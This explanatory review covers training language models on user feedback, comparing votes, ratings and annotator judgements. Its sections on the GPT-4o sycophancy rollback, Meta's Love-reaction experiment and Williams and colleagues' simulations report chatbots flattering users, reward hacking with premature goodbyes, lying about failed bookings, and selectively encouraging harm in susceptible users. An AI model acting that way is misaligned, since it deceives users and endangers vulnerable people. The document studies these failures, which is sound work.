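Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, take the idea of an artificial vote further. To train a model to write like a particular person, they count that person's own past texts as thumbs up and other people's texts as thumbs down. No one actually votes, so "binary feedback" here refers to the form of the training loss.

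Other people's texts, such as headlines, are poor negative examples because they have many of the qualities the target user wants. Plain KTO and BCO penalised these shared qualities, and on all five writing tasks they scored below a model trained only to imitate the user's past texts. The scores were for ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated text shares with the one the user wrote.

Ma and colleagues correct for this by treating the other texts as an unlabelled mixture. If $\alpha$ is the estimated overlap with the user's own preferences, the loss becomes

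$$L = L_{\text{own, up}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\left(0,\; L_{\text{others, down}} - \alpha L_{\text{own, down}}\right)$$

The last term estimates how much of the penalty on other people's texts falls on qualities the user shares, and subtracts that amount. On titles for scholarly articles, ROUGE-1 was 0.491 for KTO, 0.507 for BCO, 0.510 for plain imitation and 0.539 for the corrected method. The corrected method also had the highest ROUGE-1 on the other four tasks.

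The gain depends on a good estimate of $\alpha$, and the method needs access to other users' raw texts, which Ma and colleagues recognise as a privacy risk. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that corrections of this type usually assume that the labelled examples are a fair sample, which votes are not. This is a problem for extending the correction to silent users by treating their missing votes as a mixture of satisfied and dissatisfied.

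### Predicting real likes and dislikes

UXBench, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, uses real user reactions. It draws on more than 70,000 interactions with a Chinese AI assistant, from users who had agreed to share their logs. In the first of its three tasks, a judge predicts from the conversation whether the user was satisfied. The task uses 1,000 responses that users reacted to positively and 1,000 that they reacted to negatively. AI models screened the candidates for clear and representative signals, so these cases are probably easier than an ordinary sample of votes.

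Hong and colleagues tested 26 language models as judges. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models and of a judge they trained on about 17,100 other likes and dislikes.

| Judge | All responses | Liked responses | Disliked responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 92.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
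| Judge trained on votes | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 models predicted satisfaction too often. In terms of the vote model, their thresholds were lower than the users'. The trained judge correctly identified 10.9 percentage points more of the disliked responses than Claude Opus 4.7 but 7.0 points fewer of the liked ones, so much of what it learned was where to put the threshold. Asking a model to infer the user's expertise, goal and mood before judging raised accuracy on disliked responses by an average of 4.5 points across five models, while asking it to reason step by step gave no consistent gain. These results fit the idea that a vote depends on the voter as well as the response.

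People other than the user also found it hard to predict whether the user would like a response. Three experts with years of experience in customer service predicted users' reactions with accuracies of 66%, 68% and 74% on sets of 50 responses. Half the responses were liked and half disliked, so these accuracies correspond to a kappa of 0.32 to 0.48. Annotators' ratings are therefore an imperfect substitute for users' own ratings.

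The reasons for the dislikes help explain this. Hong and colleagues had an AI model identify the main fault in each disliked response. The most common was excessive length or repetition, at 34.3%, while factual errors accounted for 11.0%. An annotator who values thoroughness may approve of an answer that a user in a hurry voted down. The figures can't include errors the user didn't notice, such as the one about blood-pressure tablets in response A.

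#### More answer options, lower accuracy

Hong and colleagues then gave the AI judges a third option, "neutral". Accuracy fell for every model they compared, and Claude models labelled 38.5% of the disliked responses neutral. Hong and colleagues call this a "neutral escape" because they think the judges avoided the difficult cases.

The scoring causes part of the drop. The benchmark contains only likes and dislikes, so "neutral" is always wrong. Suppose a judge can do no better than chance on 20% of the responses. If it must guess, it gets about half of them right, which adds about 10 points to its accuracy. If it labels them neutral instead, it loses those points, even though its ability to tell likes from dislikes hasn't changed and its answers now reflect its uncertainty.

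Hong and colleagues conclude that neither graded nor multi-attribute scores improved the match with users' reactions. With scales from 1–4 up to 1–7, three leading models detected between 42.6% and 59.4% of the disliked responses. With sets of separate criteria, including the five HelpSteer2 qualities, they detected between 20.0% and 42.4%.

To compare a rating of 3 out of 5 with a dislike, somebody has to decide whether a 3 counts as a like or a dislike. A higher cut-off identifies more dislikes but also misclassifies more likes. With separate criteria, somebody also has to decide how to weigh a low score for verbosity against a high one for correctness. The yes-or-no question avoids these decisions because it has the same form as the recorded label. If the assistant had asked its users for ratings from 1 to 5, a judge that answered yes or no would have been at a disadvantage. Bansal and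 colleagues' results for choices hinted at a similar effect with people.

A smaller test compared pairs of responses on 30 prompts. Scoring each response separately from 1 to 4 matched the trained judge's preference in only 13.3% of cases, mostly because 60% of the pairs got identical scores. Direct comparison matched it in 46.7% of cases, and human annotators in 83.3%. The coarse scale lost information about which response was better. But the test used very few pairs, and the standard was again a judge trained on likes and dislikes.

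Hong and colleagues show that a binary question is the best way to predict a binary record, which is useful for a product team that wants to know how its users will vote. They don't claim that user experience is inherently binary, and they say that yes-or-no labels can't explain why a user is dissatisfied. Their finding is also not evidence that votes measure response quality better than ratings or separate scores do.

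The same limit applies to the other two tasks, where the trained judge classifies new responses as good or bad. On 4,900 prompts whose original answers had received negative feedback, the judge rated 57.1% of responses from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as good. On 500 conversations in which the user had just complained, the best result was 12.8%. Hong and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same prompt that came from different models and got opposite verdicts, and found that the opening sentence was a key difference. A direct "You are right" did better than a formulaic thank-you for the correction. Users may well prefer the direct opening, but it has little to do with whether the rest of the answer is true.

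### What a vote costs and how much it tells

User votes seem almost free next to paid comparisons. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as small, and expects developers to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. KTO's designers reasoned that a weaker signal could be useful if there was far more of it.

A product may yield less usable feedback than its traffic suggests. At the rate Hong and colleagues observed, collecting the 8,559 negative examples for their trained judge would take more than 5 million sessions. The developer also has to obtain consent, remove personal details and filter out reactions such as complaints about correct refusals. Collecting more votes reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if unusually annoyed users are more likely to vote.

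For a fair comparison of the formats, the same annotators should do both tasks. A vote and a forced choice each have two possible answers, but a choice requires reading two responses. In the time it takes to read 100 responses, an annotator can cast 100 votes or make 50 choices. If the strict annotator votes on both of the earlier responses, of quality 1.5 and 0.5, the votes differ 42% of the time, and when they differ, they favour the better response in 73% of cases. A direct choice would also favour the better response 73% of the time, but it would produce a winner for every pair. In the other 58% of cases the two votes match. Matching votes don't show which response is better, but they do record whether the annotator found both acceptable or neither.

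Votes are therefore an inefficient way to rank two similar responses, and are more useful for deciding whether a response is fit to show. They are most informative when about half are positive. If 95% of responses get a thumbs up, a vote carries at most 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with at most one bit when votes are evenly split. A developer could then ask annotators to apply a stricter standard, but couldn't do the same with users.

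A developer can also combine the two sources by asking a random sample of users for a vote and making the request hard to miss. The votes then give a much better estimate of how many of the usually silent users are satisfied, which is the outside information that Morandi and Viswanathan's method requires. This costs far less than having annotators judge everything.

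## What happened when users' reactions were used as a reward

Even a fair sample of votes only measures whether users liked a response. A model trained to win more approval can do so by being right, or by flattering people and leaving out bad news. OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they included users' reactions in the reward for a deployed chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

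OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. To limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

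OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory (information kept from a user's earlier conversations) and included fresher training data, among other things. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift.

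This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. The company named several contributing changes and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, for example by reporting on a version trained without them. The episode is good evidence that a reward that includes votes can go wrong, but weaker evidence that the votes were the main cause.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but changes that look beneficial alone can still cause a problem together. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores the accurate response about blood-pressure tablets 0.30 points above the flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. With any one change, the accurate response still leads by 0.18 points, but with all three, the flattering response leads by 0.06. Testing each change separately would not reveal a problem of this kind.

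Tests of the finished update also failed to detect the sycophancy. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Such tests measure votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. A test that counts thumbs up can't reveal that a model has learned to get them through flattery, because flattery improves the result. The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations were also good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

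The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its list of changes did not include removing votes from the reward.

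### Meta's Love reactions

Meta's experiment is more informative about the effect of the signal itself, because the researchers trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of it. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and pick a heart, the Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. The researchers trained a classifier, called P[Love], to predict from the conversation whether a response would get a heart.

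The classifier's training set had a million examples, with the share of Love reactions raised to 10%. The other 900,000 were responses that received no Love reaction, and these counted as negative. The classifier therefore partly learned which messages people tend to react to, so a friendly goodbye can score higher than other messages without being better.

#### What the resampling changes

Raising the share of positive examples is harmless for ranking. It changes the odds of a Love reaction from 1 to 999 in real use to 1 to 9 in training, an increase by a factor of 111. If the examples in each class are a random selection, the odds for every response grow by the same factor. For a response whose real chance of a heart is $p$, a well-fitted classifier will therefore predict a chance $p'$ with

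$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log 111$$

The last term is about 4.7. Adding it to every response's log-odds doesn't change how the responses rank, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. A real chance of 0.1% becomes a prediction of 10%, 0.5% becomes 36% and 1% becomes 53%. To recover realistic rates, a developer has to subtract 4.7 from the log-odds before converting them to probabilities.

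Averages of the uncorrected predictions are less safe to compare, because they can favour the model that would get fewer hearts. Suppose every response from one model has a 0.5% chance of a heart, while half of another model's responses have a 1% chance and half have a 0.1% chance. The second model would get more hearts, at an average of 0.55%, but the uncorrected predictions would average 36% for the first model and 31% for the second. This could matter because Meta used average scores to compare models.

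The researchers took ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on Love reactions and averaged the P[Love] scores of each version's responses to 10,000 fixed prompts. The correlation between these averages and the changes in Love reactions during A/B tests was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. This shows that P[Love] could forecast Love reactions for models that weren't trained to raise it. It is much weaker evidence about models that were.

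#### Whether a heart means a satisfied user

Meta chose the heart partly because it was linked to retention, meaning that a user was still active in the second week. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* estimates that the odds of retention were 8% higher for users whose share of messages marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These estimates adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but not for every other factor that could affect both their reactions and their retention.

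Ten percentage points is also 100 times the average rate of 0.1%. The best model in the experiment raised the rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a proportional effect would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. The link with retention suggests that hearts reflect something users value, but it doesn't show that getting more hearts will keep users.

#### Training for hearts

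The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For all three, they gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3. Both rewards were trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No Love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
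|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate rose from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,100 with the smaller weight (a 9.7% gain) and 1,280 with the larger one (28%). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives 95% intervals that correspond to gains of 0.7 to 19% for the smaller weight and 19 to 37% for the larger. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. The smaller gain is therefore in some doubt, but the larger one is secure.

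Helpfulness fell as the Love reward grew. Meta describes the losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% into 2%. The score gaps are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.07 means that an annotator would prefer the original model's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The claim in the paper's introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety seems generous for a weight of 0.3.

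P[Love] also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. The researchers tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They then left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward, which therefore has to counteract P[Love]'s pressure towards harmful responses as well as discourage those responses in general.

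#### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The model with the largest Love weight began to end conversations before users wanted to. Users often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned this pattern and produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time.

Meta found visible reward hacking only at the larger weight. The model with a weight of 0.1 didn't repeat its goodbyes, but when a user greeted it partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting. It also used "bye" almost three times as often as the original model, and both Love-trained models ended about half as many messages with a follow-up question. The same shift therefore seems to have begun at the smaller weight, though it was less obvious.

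The sign-offs probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If about 2% of messages gained a "bye" and got hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, whereas the actual increase was 28%. Most of the gain must have come from a less conspicuous change, which the researchers think was a more cheerful tone. Response length hardly changed. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

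A warmer tone may be an improvement for someone who wants company. But *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concludes that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A reward like this would score the warm response about blood-pressure tablets higher than the accurate one. Banning "bye" wouldn't correct that mistake, and anyone tracking only the rising number of hearts would miss it.

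### When only some users are easy to please

The Love-trained models became more cheerful with everybody, but a model that knows something about a user can do more harm by adapting its flattery to them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, because training a model this way on real people would be expensive and could harm them.

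Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and created conversations in which the chatbot could easily win the user's approval by responding harmfully. Some users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal. Others asked for help with a booking that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or wanted agreement with their politics. A second language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

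Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every user rewarded it. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and reacted badly when told about it. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medication from work. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid notice.

Real users would often reject harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues set up the therapy-like conversations so that most users rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful responses and behaved normally with the rest. User profiles helped the model tell the two groups apart, for instance by implying that a person was gullible.

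A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement gains $g$ points of reward with a susceptible user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. A model that treats everyone alike gains from it only if

$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l$$

so $g$ has to be more than 49 times as large as $l$. A model that can recognise the susceptible users can limit the harmful responses to them, and then any gain at all is enough. The 2% may also have had more influence than their number suggests. If Williams and colleagues chose the top sixteenth from all users together, as their outline of the method implies, 2% of users could supply up to a third of the positive examples. Real votes can have the same effect. If 2% of users vote ten times as often as the others, they cast 17% of the votes.

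The model could also target susceptible users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In other versions of the experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the model learned to identify them by their favourite colour when that was the only clue. When all users began with identical messages, the model had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, who would not have rewarded the behaviour.

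#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

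Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed despite the harmful behaviour, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour continued. Testing for sycophancy before release, as OpenAI promised to do, is worthwhile, but a test can miss the problem if it doesn't reproduce the cues the model has learned to respond to.

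These experiments show what training can do with susceptible users, but they don't measure how many such users exist or how they vote. The simulated users rewarded harmful responses because Williams and colleagues told them to, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The model was also small and is now old, although they found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

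#### Evidence from real votes

Data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest that real users sometimes approve of responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that they are being persecuted, or writing every message a user sends to a romantic partner. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

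The researchers then examined conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher rate of thumbs up than the baseline, and this held for each of the three kinds of risk. If a developer rewarded those votes directly, training would push the model towards the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues.

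The comparison doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval. Risky conversations were most common in personal areas such as relationships, where people may be more likely to thank a chatbot whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that users knowingly want to hand over a decision. The ratings measured potential for harm rather than actual harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards.

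### The case for listening to users

Annotators are still an imperfect substitute for users. Meta's researchers reasonably argue that conventional training optimises for preferences set by researchers' guidelines, while the people using the product have their own goals and circumstances. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, customer-service experts who tried to predict whether users had liked a response were wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. An annotator can't know, for example, that the user had already tried the suggested fix.

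Using votes instead of comparisons is also only a small handicap, as the KTO experiments with artificial votes suggested. In a side experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* similarly converted a public dataset of annotators' choices into votes by keeping only one response from each pair. A reward model trained on these votes was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs, and the difference became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

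A thumbs down is probably more useful than a thumbs up for finding faults. Even in its account of the failed update, OpenAI said that a thumbs down "usually means something went wrong". Instead of putting the vote into the reward, a developer can send the conversation to an annotator. If a user voted down the accurate response about blood-pressure tablets, the annotator would see that the advice was sound and could still record that it was too blunt. But reviewing only the responses that users voted down would miss the warm, wrong response that a satisfied user had voted up, so the developer should also review a sample of approved responses.

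#### What developers were saying in 2026

Users' reactions play a smaller role in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later account of its social chatbots. Annotators' choices provide the main reward, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering, while Meta could control the quality of annotation. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation. It ultimately used only the predictions for thumbs up and continuing, and only to help select responses for the model to imitate. How to use such signals in reinforcement learning is an open research question, according to the paper.

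The results also weaken the claim that annotators can't represent users. With annotators' choices as the main reward, seven of the eight versions released between 2024 and 2025 increased engagement in A/B tests, though other changes, such as image generation, also contributed. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't show that annotators would do as well for other goals, since they were asked specifically which response was more engaging. Engagement also measures what users do, so it misses some of the same things that votes miss.

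Annotators' choices didn't prevent over-optimisation either. For the twelfth version, a reward model scored the new responses above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. After release, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable, and it now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. The model had also started using far more emojis. Any learned reward can fail like this, but here annotators could correct the fault because the team could change their guidelines, which isn't possible with users.

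Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also connect the problem to human feedback in general. They write that human feedback still plays a central part in training, alongside newer methods that use written principles, and that most preference data capture short-term preferences. They tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses and found that it also sometimes preferred the response with more potential to disempower the user. Replacing users' votes with annotators' judgements gives the model less opportunity to exploit an individual, but an annotator who spends a minute on a response can't see its long-term effects either.

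### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message sometimes gives a reason for their reaction, which a vote does not. Someone may write that the code crashes, or that they asked for a table. *WildReward* found feedback in fewer than a fifth of these follow-up messages, but that is still a lot of text. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on this kind of text without votes or a reward model.

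Their method uses the fact that a language model can often correct itself once it has read the complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the original question again, this time with the user's later message attached. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of the old answer, meaning each word or piece of a word, would have been if the model had known what the user was going to say. For token $y_i$, the training signal is

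$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. If a token had a probability of 40% originally and 10% with the complaint attached, the signal is −1.4, and training makes it less likely. In the example, the "YES" survives and the unwanted explanation gets the penalty. A thumbs down would have applied to the whole answer.

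The signal is close to zero when the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, as when a user gets a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4. This is an advantage over treating silence as a label, because nobody has to decide whether an unrelated message counts as approval.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. They used one set of conversations that earlier researchers had selected for containing feedback, and another drawn at random.

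| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations produced small gains on every benchmark. Random conversations gave smaller gains and slightly worse results in mathematics and coding, so most of the value depends on finding messages that contain feedback. Results also varied with the model. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The answers in the data came from older OpenAI models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a deployed model learns repeatedly from reactions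 to its own answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested that kind of repeated learning with simulated users who had fixed tastes, such as a preference for short and casual replies. The adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted to the new taste.

The same speed is a risk when the user is wrong. If someone answers the accurate advice about blood-pressure tablets with "Stop being so negative, I feel great", a model given this message may assign a higher probability to reassuring words and a lower one to the warning. Training would then move it towards the sycophantic answer, and none of the five benchmarks is designed to detect that. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages can reward evasive or misleading responses and that their method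 can't distinguish well-meant signals from hostile ones. They suggest that the prompt containing the user's message could also include principles for interpreting it, so that the model learns from justified corrections without adapting to every complaint.

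## Scoring several qualities instead of one

A developer can learn what went wrong from a complaint such as "the code crashes", but not from a vote, a rating or a choice. Annotators can provide similar information about every response by scoring several qualities, or axes, separately. An annotator might give response A, the warm but wrong answer about blood-pressure tablets, a 1 for correctness and a 5 for coherence, which shows that the problem is correctness.

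Adding a question to a rating form does not always add information. Two axes are distinct if annotators can tell them apart, they vary independently across the responses, and scoring both changes what the trained model does. Annotators can easily tell correctness from length, but they may not be able to tell clarity from readability. Even correctness and relevance could fail to vary independently in a dataset where the weaker model was usually both wrong and off topic. An axis that doesn't change the trained model can still show a team what to fix.

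### Two forms with many questions

InstructGPT's labellers filled in the 1-to-7 score and the eleven yes-or-no flags for one response at a time. Some flags record faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or denigrating a protected group, while others record neutral features, such as expressing an opinion. The labellers then ranked all the responses, and their instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

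Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model only on the rankings, after dropping ties, and used the flags to measure how the models behaved. InstructGPT, for example, made up information in 21% of its answers to tasks such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. A ranking alone could have shown that people preferred InstructGPT, but not that it made up information less often. Most of the other flags came up too rarely to show reliable differences between the models.

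Ouyang and colleagues originally asked labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but labellers had to guess too much about how somebody would use the text. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones about things visible in the response, such as sexual or violent content.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects train models on graded scores. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the original dataset of 37,120 responses, which about 200 annotators rated on the same five axes as HelpSteer2-Preference, from helpfulness to verbosity. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues kept these axes, each scored from 0 to 4, but made the labelling more careful. At least three annotators rated each response, and each annotator rated two responses to the same prompt in succession. The form also had a pass-or-fail safety question and checkboxes for specific faults, such as missing information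 or contradictions.

The guidelines include a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. For correctness, a 4 means that everything is accurate and nothing necessary is missing. A 3 allows a small omission but no misleading information, and a 2 covers a mixture of correct and incorrect information. The rubric gives annotators a shared standard, but its correctness score combines accuracy with completeness. An accurate answer that leaves out most of what the user needed can get the same low score as a complete answer full of errors. The checkboxes help to separate these cases if annotators tick them.

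### How distinct the five HelpSteer axes are

The table gives each axis's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and the weighted kappa between annotators at the start of the project and after all filtering.

| Axis | What a high score means | Correlation with helpfulness | Kappa at the start | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Does what the user was really asking for | – | 0.465 | 0.791 |
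| Correctness | Accurate and complete | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | Clear, consistent and free of repetition | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | Sophisticated vocabulary and sentences | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | Wordy or detailed | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Helpfulness and correctness are nearly one axis. The guidelines describe helpfulness as the overall quality rating, so it summarises the other scores. In the last filtering step, Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which annotators differed widely about helpfulness, without looking at the other axes. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness and from 0.715 to 0.793 for correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Annotators who disagreed about whether a response was helpful were evidently disagreeing about whether it was correct.

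The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was lower in the original HelpSteer, at 0.853. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models write coherently almost every time, so how helpful a response is now depends mainly on whether it is correct. Less noisy ratings could also explain some of the rise, because random errors weaken a correlation and HelpSteer had only one annotator per response.

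Verbosity most clearly passes the independence test. Its near-zero correlation with helpfulness suggests that annotators did not simply reward length, but the correlation could also be near zero because they preferred medium-length answers and marked down both terse and rambling ones. Coherence is hard to assess because the average score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every response gets the top score, kappa tends to be low and the score does little to distinguish responses.

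### The halo effect

A high correlation between two scores can mean that the qualities really go together, or it can come from the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every separate score. An annotator who finds a response charming may give it a high score for correctness without checking its medical claim, and one irritated by a clumsy opening may start to suspect factual errors.

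Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowdworkers judge separate qualities independently by showing them some responses that had been written for a different prompt. Mismatching a response and a prompt makes the response less relevant, but it doesn't add false statements or contradictions. The crowdworkers correctly kept their judgements of repetition and formatting the same, but they reported more factual errors and contradictions. Their instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of what the prompt asked. Hosking and colleagues think that people form a first impression and then find errors to match it.

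Answering the separate questions can also influence the overall score. Overall scores from people who had just checked for errors correlated more strongly with those errors than scores from people who had not. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, which fits the order of the questions, but a halo effect on the error labels would produce the same pattern. A developer who wants to know how closely two qualities are actually related should have different people score each one, so that one person's first impression can't affect both scores.

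#### Confident errors

Tone can also affect judgements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues instructed five language models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or assertively and persuasively, and included a baseline with no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked each response for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

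| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses. The researchers' error rates were 12.5% for cautious responses and 24.6% for assertive ones, but they checked only about 300 responses across five conditions, so each rate could be off by around 10 points. The difference may therefore be due to chance, or to the cautious responses being shorter and making fewer claims. Still, nothing suggests that assertive responses were more accurate, and the gap of more than 20 points between crowdworkers and researchers is too large to be due to chance.

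Separate scores for correctness do not remove the bias towards confident writing. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to score assertive responses as if they contained fewer errors. High agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem, because people can agree on an answer that none of them has checked. In a related experiment, crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, but this does not show that their judgements were correct.

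### What an overall score already contains

People who give a single verdict also weigh several qualities, but they don't record how. Hosking and colleagues estimated these weights by having one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten types of error and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5. They then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the flagged errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

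This could mean that people care less about accuracy than about getting an answer. It could also mean that they did not notice the errors, which seems likely given how many the crowdworkers missed in the experiment on tone. If so, better fact-checking might change overall scores as much as a new axis would.

Asking annotators to judge quality without defining it leaves even more to them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 graduate students deliberately general instructions to judge the "quality" of responses. The students rated single responses and chose between pairs, doing one task first and the other later. Of the cases that were ambiguous in at least one format, by the paper's combined measure, only 25% were ambiguous in both. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different aspects of quality.

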